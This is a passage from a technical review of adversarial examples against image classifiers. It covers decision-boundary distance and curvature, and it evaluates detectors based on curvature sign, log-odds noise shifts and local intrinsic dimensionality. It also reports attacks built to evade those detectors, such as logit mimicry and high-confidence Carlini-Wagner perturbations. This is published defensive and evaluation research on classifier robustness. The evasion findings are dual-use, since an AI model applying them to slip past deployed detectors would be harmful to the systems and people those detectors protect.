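The linear approximation gets worse further from the image, at a rate that depends on the network. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares an adversarially trained ImageNet network with one trained under a penalty on the size of its input gradient. The two had very similar gradient sizes at the original images, but along the path of a PGD attack, the gradients and the curvature of the loss soon became larger on the network trained with the penalty. Measurements at the original image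 can therefore miss a difference that affects where an attack ends up.

### Curvature and its sign

The Hessian term describes how the boundary bends. At a boundary point, a plane that contains the normal and one direction along the surface cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature κ of this curve measures the bend in that direction. Its size is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at that point. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) defines the principal curvatures by repeated maximisation. The first is the largest κ over all directions along the surface, the second is the largest κ over the directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. A boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures, or 3,071 for CIFAR-10, and their average is the mean curvature.

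Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, treat curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away. The boundary point nearest to an image can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature, R, is larger than the point's distance from the image, since a tighter bend would bring another part of the boundary closer.

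Curvature affects how much farther a badly aimed attack must travel to cross the boundary. If the boundary distance is d and the curvature is κ, then at a sideways offset t the boundary lies at a height of about d − ½κt² above the image. If d = 1, an attack that leaves the image at 45 degrees to the shortest route reaches a flat boundary after a distance of 1.41, a boundary with κ = 0.4 after 1.21, and one with κ = −0.4 after 1.95. Under a fixed budget, a badly aimed attack therefore ends further inside the wrong class when the curvature is positive.

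With enough positive curvature, an image can cross the boundary by moving sideways alone. In the example with κ = 0.4, a sideways move of 2.24 is enough. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) proves that when the boundary has positive curvature in the same directions near many images, a single perturbation along those directions can change many labels. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) extends the argument to negative curvature. Negative curvature is positive when seen from the other side of the boundary, so a sideways move in a direction of negative curvature can return an adversarial image to its original class. Detectors that add noise to an image could benefit from this, because random noise moves an image almost entirely sideways.

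Curvature is hard to measure in many neural networks because they use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that such a network looks smooth only at a scale larger than the pieces. Researchers therefore either estimate curvature from gradients at separate points or train networks with smooth activations.

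*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports early measurements of the decision boundary's curvature in two small convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network, near 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. In both networks, most principal curvatures were close to zero. The paper also uses an imbalance between the remaining positive and negative curvatures to detect attacks. The theory in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* suggests much stronger bending, with some curvatures growing exponentially with depth, but it applies to networks with random weights.

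There is also some dispute about the curvature formulas. Paiton and colleagues tested earlier ones on spheres, where every principal curvature must equal 1/R for a sphere of radius R. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis gave errors thousands of times larger than the true curvature on some spheres. The formula from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* also failed, but less seriously. On spheres of radius 0.1, where the true curvature is 10, its average error was 5 in two dimensions, 2 in five and 1 in ten. A single spurious zero in an otherwise correct list of curvatures would cause the same errors, but it would make little difference for an image, where the list has thousands of entries. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier studies may have calculated correct values for their own cases.

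### Boundary distance across networks and during training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, divided by the length of the image and averaged over images, for six older networks. On MNIST this ratio was 20 percent for LeNet and 11 percent for a fully connected network. On CIFAR-10 it was 3.0 percent for a version of LeNet and 2.3 percent for Network in Network. The ratio thus differed by less than a factor of two between architectures tested on the same dataset, but by a factor of about four to nine between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

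The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of networks by perturbation size. On ImageNet, the average DeepFool perturbation was larger for CaffeNet (0.27 percent of the image's norm) than for GoogLeNet (0.19 percent), but the average FGSM perturbation was smaller (3.5 against 4.7 percent). The FGSM figures partly reflect how well its single step suits each network. Using them to match attack strength would wrongly give GoogLeNet the larger budget, although DeepFool fooled it with smaller perturbations.

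Boundary distance also changes as a network trains. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track this distance while training convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then shrank, even late in training, when the error rate was already low. The decline was the same for training and test images.

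Adversarial training largely prevented the decline in distance to the decision boundary seen under ordinary training. Since the architectures were the same, their limited capacity alone could not explain the decline, and Mickisch and colleagues left the cause open. Comparisons between architectures have to control the number of training passes, because it can alter boundary distance.

Mickisch and colleagues also found that misclassified clean images are on average much closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones, which helps explain why detectors are likely to flag them.

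### Fifty directions around each image

The shortest perturbation describes only one direction. To find out how many others lead to a nearby boundary, Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for a small perturbation δ by minimising

1/L(x + δ) + c‖δ‖

where L is the cross-entropy loss and c is a penalty that the procedure adjusts as it runs. The perturbation had to change the label and keep every pixel value within its valid range. They then repeated the search with the extra requirement that each new perturbation be perpendicular to all the previous ones, and stopped after 50. The first perturbation estimates the boundary distance, and later ones tend to be longer. All the lengths are upper estimates, because the search may miss a shorter perturbation.

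Keeping adversarial directions perpendicular is harder than earlier work assumed. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues counted these directions with a method that chose them first and then clipped pixel values to the valid range. Clipping changes the angles between directions, and when Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions remained perpendicular.

The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and sub-linearly with the number of directions, with most of the growth in the first few. The table gives the accuracy after perturbations of various ℓ2 lengths along the first and tenth directions. Without perturbation, accuracy was 95.3 percent for the ordinary network and 90.8 percent for the adversarially trained one.

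| Perturbation length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

On the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.25 along the tenth direction still fooled the classifier on most images. An attacker who has to avoid the most obvious direction, perhaps because a detector checks for it, can use many others with perturbations that are almost as short. The boundary was several times further away on the adversarially trained network, where perturbations became visible at around the twentieth direction. On the ordinary network, they remained hard to see beyond the fiftieth.

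Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary between these directions by searching for it along 100 random directions within each subspace (the set of all combinations of the chosen directions). The distance to the boundary varied smoothly, which is evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. However, they left out every direction in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. At least 40 percent of the directions remained for the ordinary network and at least 60 percent for the adversarially trained one. The excluded directions probably include many of those with the longest distances, so the reported averages may be too low.

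The curvature measurements used 50 of the images, ten adversarial directions per image, and networks with a smooth activation function called ELU. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. On the ordinary network, the mean curvature near images tended to be negative, so on balance the boundary bent away from the image. It also bent much more within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. After adversarial training, the boundary was flatter and further from the images, and it flattened most in the adversarial directions.

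### Training method and architecture

Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method has a much stronger effect on boundary distance and curvature than architecture or test accuracy. Their evidence about training is direct, because they compared identical ResNet-50s with and without adversarial training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the same flattening in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. On ImageNet, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports that adversarial training and the gradient penalty each reduced a normalised measure of loss curvature more than a thousandfold. Loss curvature depends on the scale of the logits as well as the shape of the boundary, so this figure is not directly comparable with the boundary curvatures.

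The evidence about architecture is more limited. According to the appendices, the only CIFAR-10 architectures in the study were ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16, a deeper and wider residual network. The study did not include VGG, MobileNet or any vision transformer.

With ordinary training, the two networks had similar boundary distances. With adversarial training, the WideResNet's boundary was further away, but Paiton and colleagues attribute more of this gap to its different training settings than to its architecture. Because measuring curvature takes so much computation, they measured the WideResNet's on only 10 images and in eight-dimensional subspaces. They trained each CIFAR-10 network once because five training runs on MNIST had differed little. The results therefore show that two related networks can have similar boundaries, but not that architecture has little effect in general.

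There is slight evidence that transformers behave differently. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026), the average size of the input gradient varied more between batches of images for the transformer ViT-B/16 (relative variation 0.345) than for two convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 (0.268) and ResNet-18 (0.247). A distance estimate based on a single gradient may therefore be less reliable on ViT-B/16. But this variation does not directly measure how far away the boundary is or how it bends.

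### Stability under random noise

Some detectors add random noise to an image and check whether the label changes. With a linear classifier, an image at distance d from the boundary keeps its label with probability Φ(d/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.1 from the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.061 has a typical length of 3.4, or 34 times the boundary distance, but changes the label only 5 percent of the time because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary.

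Because noise moves an image mostly parallel to the boundary, even slight curvature can change which side the image lands on. On average, noise shifts the effective position of the boundary by ½σ² times the sum of the principal curvatures. Suppose σ is 0.1 and there are 3,071 principal curvatures with a mean of −0.01, which corresponds to a circle of radius 100. The boundary then shifts 0.15 away from the clean image. An adversarial image 0.05 past the boundary would keep its wrong label in 69 percent of noisy copies if the boundary were flat, but in only 15 percent if it were curved. For a clean image 0.1 from the boundary, the share of copies with the correct label would rise from 84 to 99 percent with curvature, so the two images would be much easier to tell apart. These figures assume that the curvature stays the same as far out as the noise reaches, which may not be true of a real network.

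*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measured stability under noise directly. It defines an image's persistence as the noise level up to which at least 70 percent of noisy copies keep the image's label. If the boundary is flat, persistence is 1.91 times the distance to the boundary, so two images at equal distances on opposite sides have equal persistence. But along a straight path from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version of it, persistence on VGG-16 fell sharply as the path crossed the boundary. Bell and colleagues concluded that the boundary curves so that more of the nearby space belongs to the original class, which agrees with the negative mean curvature that Paiton and colleagues found.

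The average persistence of clean and attacked images varied greatly between networks. The one-layer networks in the table differ only in the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

| Network | Dataset | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, strong regularisation | MNIST | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| One layer, weak regularisation | MNIST | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | MNIST | 0.65 | 0.56 |
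| Convolutional, 32 channels | MNIST | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

On the one-layer networks, attacked images were on average more stable than clean ones. Attacks on these networks needed perturbations up to about two and a half times as large as those for the convolutional network, and they left the images deep inside the wrong class. A detector that flagged unstable images would probably rank clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones on the one-layer networks, but the same rule looks promising for the convolutional network.

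AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network from 2012, and VGG-16 differed mainly in the persistence of attacked images. Clean images were about three times as persistent as attacked ones on AlexNet and about thirteen times as persistent on VGG-16. Under PGD, attacked images had a persistence of 0.0050 on AlexNet and 0.0012 on VGG-16, although the average perturbation was nearly the same size on both networks, so larger perturbations do not explain the gap. The ImageNet averages come from a single class, goldfinch, and from pretrained networks whose training Bell and colleagues did not match. The averages also do not show how much the clean and attacked values overlap, and ROC-AUC depends on that overlap.

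### From the boundary to a detection score

How well the decision boundary predicts detectability depends on what the detector uses. A detector that adds noise and counts label changes uses only labels, so the full boundary around an image would determine its score. Confidence also depends on the logits, which can differ by more than a scale factor between networks with the same boundary. Suppose the correct-class logit minus the wrong-class logit is F in one two-class network and F³ in another. At a point where F = −2, the first network gives the wrong class a probability of 88 percent and the second gives it more than 99.9 percent. Where F = −0.5, the first is more confident, at 62 percent compared with 53 percent. Two networks with matching boundary measurements could therefore need different confidence-based detectors.

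Even for a noise-based detector, boundary distance and curvature can have opposite effects. On the ordinary ResNet-50 measured by Paiton and colleagues, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is at least five times the boundary distance for nearly half of the images, so PGD could push those images deep into the wrong class. On their adversarially trained ResNet-50, most images would not reach the boundary under the same budget, and the successful attacks would tend to stop close to it, where noise can more easily restore the original label. But the adversarially trained network also has a flatter boundary, so noise would be less likely to carry those images back. Neither Paiton and colleagues nor Bell and colleagues ran a detector, and their measurements do not show which effect is larger.

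## Statistical tests built on boundary geometry

Three detectors published between 2017 and 2019 compute scores based on claims about the geometry around an image. One estimates which way the decision boundary bends, another measures how the logits shift under random noise, and the third uses the distances from the image to its neighbours. A high detection rate for any of them may be due to the shape of the network's boundary, in which case the signal should persist under a different attack and may differ between architectures. It may instead be due to where the attack stops, and then a different attack on the same network could remove the signal.

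### The sign of the curvature

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues used the curvature of the decision boundary to detect attacks. They had found that the boundary near natural images has more negative than positive curvature, so on average it bends away from the image. Crossing the boundary reverses the sign of the curvature. For example, if the wrong class occupies a disc of radius 5 and a clean image lies just outside it, the edge of the disc bends away from the image, with a curvature of −0.2. If an attack moves the image just inside, the edge bends around it and the curvature becomes +0.2. The detector flags an image as adversarial when the average curvature seen from its position is above a threshold close to zero.

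An image has thousands of principal curvatures, so the detector estimates their average from random directions. Let k be the class that the network predicts, and let Fᵢ = fᵢ − fₖ be the logit of another class i minus the logit of k. With L classes and T random directions v of length 1, the score is

ρ = (1/LT) Σᵢ Σⱼ vⱼᵀGᵢvⱼ, with Gᵢ = PHᵢP/‖∇Fᵢ‖₂

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of Fᵢ, and P removes the part of a vector that is parallel to the gradient, leaving only movement along the surface. If the detector flags an image, it also guesses the original label by choosing the class i with the highest positive curvature.

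Strictly, the curvature should come from the nearest point on the boundary, but the detector saves time by computing Gᵢ at the image itself, assuming the boundary is close. On a ReLU network such as VGG-19, an implementation has to estimate the curvature from gradients at separate points, and the spacing of those points affects the score.

Fawzi and colleagues first checked the sign of the curvature at boundary points on CIFAR-10, using DeepFool as the attack. The sign was correct for 97 percent of clean images and 96 percent of perturbed ones on LeNet, and for 94 and 93 percent on Network in Network. (The published table has the signs reversed, but in the text and the algorithm, negative curvature is associated with clean images.) On ImageNet, they ran the faster estimate on three pretrained networks. With the best threshold, its accuracy on GoogLeNet was above 95 percent. It recovered the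 original label of 92 percent of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88 percent on CaffeNet and 74 percent on VGG-19. DeepFool stops at the boundary of whichever network it attacks, so different amounts of overshoot probably do not explain the gap between networks. The networks differed in both architecture and training, and either could be responsible.

Part of the signal is a property of the network. Fawzi and colleagues combined the most curved directions near 100 training images into a shared set, and found that the boundary also curved strongly in those directions near other images. On LeNet, projecting a DeepFool perturbation onto the span of 200 shared directions preserved 64 percent of its length, compared with 25 percent for random noise. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly argue that networks resist random noise because the boundary is almost flat in many directions, and are vulnerable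 to attacks because it curves strongly in a few.

The detector can use this signal only if the attack stops near the boundary. When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the GoogLeNet perturbations by 2 and by 5, detection got worse, even though the network and its boundary had not changed. The larger perturbations moved the images to points where the local curvature poorly predicted the curvature at the boundary. They therefore recommended combining the method with other detectors, which at the time had the most trouble with very small perturbations.

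More recent curvature measurements by Paiton and colleagues support the geometric claim but suggest a limit on the detector. The boundary of their ordinary ResNet-50 was more strongly curved between a test image and an adversarial example than between two test images, and adversarial training flattened it in both places. A detector that depends on the sign of the curvature would have a weaker signal on an adversarially trained network, even with the same architecture, though Paiton and colleagues did not test such a detector.

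### The log-odds noise test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) argued in *The Odds are Odd* that common attacks fit a perturbation so closely to one image that random noise partly undoes it. Adding noise to an attacked image should therefore push its logits back towards the true class, whereas adding noise to a clean image should not shift the logits in any consistent direction.

The test compares pairs of logits. If the network predicts class y, the log-odds of another class z are

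f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) − f_y(x)

which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities and is negative for every z. Adding noise η changes the log-odds by

g_{y,z}(x, η) = f_{y,z}(x + η) − f_{y,z}(x)

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the same shift can be ordinary for one pair and unusual for another. Roth and colleagues therefore computed the mean μ_{y,z} and standard deviation σ_{y,z} of the shift on clean training images of class y, and standardised each new shift:

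ḡ_{y,z}(x, η) = (g_{y,z}(x, η) − μ_{y,z}) / σ_{y,z}

The detection score for each class z is the average of ḡ over many draws of noise. The detector flags the image if any score reaches its threshold τ_{y,z}, and the simplest estimate of the true label is the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most.

Suppose a network labels an image "cat", with a logit of 10 for "cat" and 7 for "dog". The log-odds of "dog" relative to "cat" are −3. If they rise to −1.5 on average under noise, the shift is 1.5. If the shift for clean cat images has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised score is 3. A threshold of 2.5 would flag the image as a possible dog.

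Multiplying all of a network's logits by a constant multiplies the shift, its mean and its standard deviation by the same amount, so the score does not change. This removes one obstacle to comparing networks. Each network still needs its own means, standard deviations and thresholds for every ordered pair of classes, and CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs. Roth and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping the false positive rate below 1 percent on a separate set of clean and attacked images. Choosing thresholds this way requires attacked images, although computing the score does not.

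The test used 256 noisy copies of each image from each of several noise sources (uniform, Bernoulli and Gaussian, at various sizes) and took a majority vote. The attack was PGD with 20 steps, at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet, the smallest values that fooled the networks on almost all images.

| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Clean images flagged | PGD images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
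| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| Seven-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| Four-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 73.5% | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | 76.5% | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 77.0% | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 70.1% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 73.3% | 0.3% | 99.9% |

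Roth and colleagues remarked that detection seemed to improve as networks became more complex. The CIFAR-10 results fit this, but the four-layer network was also far less accurate than the others. On ImageNet, the much simpler VGG-11 did slightly better than Inception V3 and ResNet-101. Detection rates on ImageNet were so close to 100 percent that they could hardly differ, while the false positive rate varied sixfold. The detection rates also appear to include perturbed images that failed to fool the network, which made up 14.5 percent of perturbed images on the four-layer network and 2.6 percent on the WideResNet.

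The ranking of the CIFAR-10 networks reversed when the attacker knew about the test and optimised each perturbation over 100 noisy copies. The WideResNet, on which ordinary PGD had been easiest to detect, now had the lowest detection rate at 71.4 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for the seven-layer network and 81.3 percent for the four-layer network. False positive rates were between 2.8 and 4.5 percent.

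Roth and colleagues also compared their noise test with published results for feature squeezing. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 55 percent of attacked images with a false positive rate below 5 percent, while the noise test caught 99 percent with a rate below 1 percent. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, feature squeezing caught 100 percent and the noise test 91.6 percent. This pattern would be expected if squeezing works best on images that stop just past the boundary. However, the feature-squeezing results came from a DenseNet and the noise-test results from other networks, so differences between the classifiers may also have contributed.

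### Adversarial cones

Roth and colleagues found that clean images lay slightly closer to the decision boundary than adversarial ones on the seven-layer network, with mean ℓ2 distances of 0.27 and 0.37. They drew a straight line from each clean image to its PGD version and used DeepFool to measure the distance to the nearest boundary along the way. On average, the line crossed the boundary after 43 percent of its length. These results do not support the explanation that noise affects adversarial images more because they lie closer to the boundary. A detector that flagged images for being close to the boundary would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order on average.

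Noise moved the logits of the attacked images in a distinctive direction. To examine the region around these images, Roth and colleagues plotted the average probability of the true class on planes spanned by the adversarial perturbation and a random direction perpendicular to it. The adversarial example lay in a cone-shaped region, which they called an adversarial cone, where the true class had a low probability. That probability rose on either side of the cone. This shape is consistent with the negative mean curvature that Fawzi and colleagues reported.

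The closeness of the original image also helps explain why noise favours the true class. For PGD with ε = 8/255, an adversarial example was only 7.5 percent as far from its original as from the nearest other image in the dataset. Still, noise alone did not usually restore the correct label on the seven-layer network. The probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other class at small and intermediate noise levels, but it never became the highest. The test works because it detects this shift even when the label does not change.

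Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, asked whether an attack could avoid the cone. They used a ResNet-56 with 92.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. They began with a targeted PGD attack using the Carlini-Wagner loss with a large margin, κ = 50, to push for confident wrong answers. This was not enough to hide the attack from the statistical test, which caught 96.6 percent of the images at a false positive rate of 1 percent when the amount of noise was suitable. With too little noise, the test caught only 38.2 percent, but a small neural network trained on the clean and noisy logits caught 97.8 percent.

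They then designed the logit mimicry attack. For each class, it records the average logits of ordinary images with and without noise, then searches for a perturbation that gives the attacked image similar logits in both conditions. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the test caught at most 2.2 percent of these images. It flagged them less often than clean images, perhaps because the attack targets the class average, while real images are scattered around it. The cone also disappeared, and the attacked images were almost as stable under noise as ordinary ones.

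Both attacks used the same network and the same budget, so the boundary was identical. The region within the attacker's reach must have contained places with a cone and places without one, and standard attacks tended to end in places with one. The noise test therefore detects a property of the boundary near the points where those attacks end. After further trials with retrained detectors, Hosseini and colleagues concluded that statistics of the logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiments support this for the detectors they tried on one ResNet, but do not show whether mimicry is equally easy on other architectures.

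A later attack study also found flaws in the test. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that the study combined PGD with a custom objective and attributed the flaws to the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) argued in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that attacked images should have high LID. Natural images occupy a small, relatively low-dimensional part of the space of possible images. An attack can change every pixel, so it probably pushes an image slightly out of that part, into a region where its nearest neighbours spread out in more directions.

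The definition comes from the volume of a ball. In m dimensions, a ball of radius r has a volume proportional to rᵐ, so the volumes V₁ and V₂ of two balls with radii r₁ and r₂ reveal the dimension:

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

LID replaces volume with F(r), the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the image. As the two radii approach each other, the formula becomes rF′(r)/F(r). LID is the limit of this expression as r approaches zero. If F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, LID equals m.

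In practice, the detector estimates LID from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ rₖ to the image's k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) ≈ −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality estimate of 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, because they are almost equally far away. Doubling every distance leaves the estimate unchanged, so it does not depend on the overall scale of a network's features.

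Ma and colleagues calculated one estimate for each layer of a network, counting steps such as pooling and dropout as layers. For each estimate, they compared the image's features with those of 100 clean images and used the nearest 20 or 30. A logistic regression then combined the estimates into a detection score. They trained it on clean images, attacked images and images with random noise of the same size as the attack, treating the noisy images as harmless. On CIFAR-10, the estimates for individual layers began to separate attacked images from the rest only in the fully connected layers near the output, and did so best at the final softmax layer.

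They tested one convolutional network on each of three datasets, including SVHN, a set of house number photos. FGM is a one-step gradient attack like FGSM. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the step, much like PGD without a random start. BIM-a stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-b always completes a fixed number of steps. JSMA alters a few pixels at a time. The table gives the ROC-AUC of the LID detector when it was trained and tested on images from the same attack.

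| Network | FGM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.969 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.922 | 0.992 |
| 12 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| 6 layers, SVHN | 0.976 | 0.876 | 0.997 | 0.951 | 0.976 |

Each network had its own dataset, so these results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the dataset. On the CIFAR-10 network, adversarial examples were easier to detect when BIM kept running after the label had changed, with the ROC-AUC rising from 0.825 to 0.998.

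Ma and colleagues then trained detectors only on FGM images and tested them on the other attacks. They included two rival measures from Feinman and colleagues, kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner had found kernel density reversed on CIFAR-10. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the prediction varies when the network randomly switches off some of its units.

| Detector trained on FGM, CIFAR-10 | FGM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
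|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.933 |
| Kernel density | 0.649 | 0.692 | 0.897 | 0.857 | 0.912 |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.027 | 0.868 | 0.913 |

The LID detector worked on every attack and did better on three than on the one it was trained on. The uncertainty detector's ROC-AUC fell to 2.65 percent on BIM-b, an almost complete reversal of the correct ranking. Ma and colleagues suggested that BIM-b, which took 50 steps, had moved the images so far into the wrong class that switching off half the units no longer changed the prediction much. Feinman and colleagues had seen the same reversal, with only 4 percent of BIM-b images more uncertain than normal images, compared with at least 74.7 percent for other attacks.

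The uncertainty scores still contained enough information to detect BIM-b. When Ma and colleagues trained the detector on BIM-b images, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.973. The direction of the signal depended on where the attack stopped, although the network and its boundary did not change.

### The dispute over local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by adding LID to the attack's objective. The attack failed on at least 95.7 percent of images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued that it failed because it was a weak attack. Following the gradient reduces the distances to an image's current neighbours, but moving the image changes which neighbours are nearest, so the gradient points the wrong way.

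Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector without using LID in the attack. They generated high-confidence adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, or about 4/255, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2 percent. The detector classified 97 percent of them as harmless, compared with 98 percent of unmodified images. They asked whether a high LID is a basic characteristic of adversarial examples or only a by-product of certain attacks.

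The detectors in that test had been trained on other kinds of attack, so training on high-confidence examples might have helped. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) checked this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, using Ma and colleagues' networks. They trained a new detector for each value of the Carlini-Wagner margin κ that they tried.

| κ | CIFAR-10 ROC-AUC | CIFAR-10 detection rate | MNIST ROC-AUC | MNIST detection rate |
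|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 89% | 0.89 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 65% | 0.86 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 43% | 0.79 | 37% |
| 30 | 0.83 | 43% | 0.78 | 31% |
| 40 | 0.83 | 40% | 0.82 | 49% |

Matched training did not restore the performance seen at κ = 0. Training on all five values together was even worse for low-confidence attacks, lowering the CIFAR-10 detection rate at κ = 0 from 89 to 45 percent. Lu and colleagues did not report false positive rates for these detection rates, so the ROC-AUC values are better for comparison.

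Distance past the boundary alone does not explain why LID misses the images further away in these results, because BIM-b also carries images well past the boundary and LID detects it almost perfectly. The next table combines both sets of results for the CIFAR-10 network. EAD is a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

| Attack | Where it stops | ROC-AUC of LID |
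|---|---|---|
| BIM-a | As soon as the label changes | 0.825 |
| EAD, κ = 0 | Close to the boundary | 0.822 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | Close to the boundary | 0.991 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | Once the wrong logit leads by 40 | 0.829 |
| BIM-b | After a fixed number of steps | 0.998 |

The distance past the boundary does not predict how well LID works. Its performance depends on where the image's features lie relative to those of clean images, which is determined by both the attack's objective and its stopping point. A Carlini-Wagner attack with a large κ keeps the perturbation small and may leave the features among those of ordinary images of the wrong class. BIM-b continues to raise the loss and may push the features beyond the range that clean images produce. Neither paper tested this explanation.

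Lu and colleagues also made adversarial examples on one network and presented them to a second network that had a LID detector. On MNIST at κ = 40, the second network classified only 5 percent of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly, and its detector caught 36 percent of the images, compared with 49 percent of those made on the second network itself. On CIFAR-10, the second network still labelled 84 percent of the transferred images correctly, so most of them were not adversarial examples for that network. The detector caught only 18 percent of these images, but this is weaker evidence against it than the MNIST result.

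A theoretical defence followed in 2021. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, considered a clean image a, its perturbed version b and another clean image c. Let x be the distance from a to c, δx the distance from a to b, and y the distance from b to c. If F is the distribution of distances from b, and y is larger than δx, then under certain smoothness conditions

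ln(F(y)/F(δx)) / ln(y/δx + η) ≤ LID(b) ≤ ln(F(y)/F(δx)) / ln(y/δx − η)

where η is a small positive number. Weerasinghe and colleagues argued that the lower bound rises with the size of the perturbation, and therefore that strongly perturbed images should have a high LID. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they moved 50 images from each dataset in directions chosen by a gradient attack, and both the bounds and the LID estimates rose with δ.

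The inequality alone does not guarantee this increase. If F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, both bounds approach m as η shrinks, whatever the size of the perturbation. The increase must come from a change in the distribution of neighbours as the image moves away from the data. The experiments also used much larger perturbations than typical attacks do, with δ up to 2.5. In the PGD attack that Roth and colleagues measured, the adversarial example was less than a tenth as far from its original as from any other image, which corresponds to a small δ. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that their bounds were numerically unstable when δ is close to zero.

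The argument may work better for a network's features than for pixels. Roth and colleagues found that an iterative attack changes the features far more than random noise of similar length, and Ma and colleagues found the clearest LID signal in the last layers. However, the theorem does not involve a classifier or a decision boundary. It relates LID to distance from the clean data, so it does not explain why two attacks on the same network that both stop close to the boundary gave ROC-AUC values of 0.82 and 0.99.

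## Perturbations against convolutional networks and transformers

Some detectors rely on where the adversarial image lies relative to the model's decision boundary, while others respond to the perturbation itself. If attacks on convolutional networks and transformers produce different patterns in the image, a detector that responds to one pattern could miss the other.

### The Fourier spectrum of a perturbation

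A Fourier transform expresses a perturbation as a sum of waves. For one colour channel of an n-by-n perturbation r,

R(u, v) = Σₐ Σᵦ r(a, b) · exp(−2πi(ua + vb)/n)

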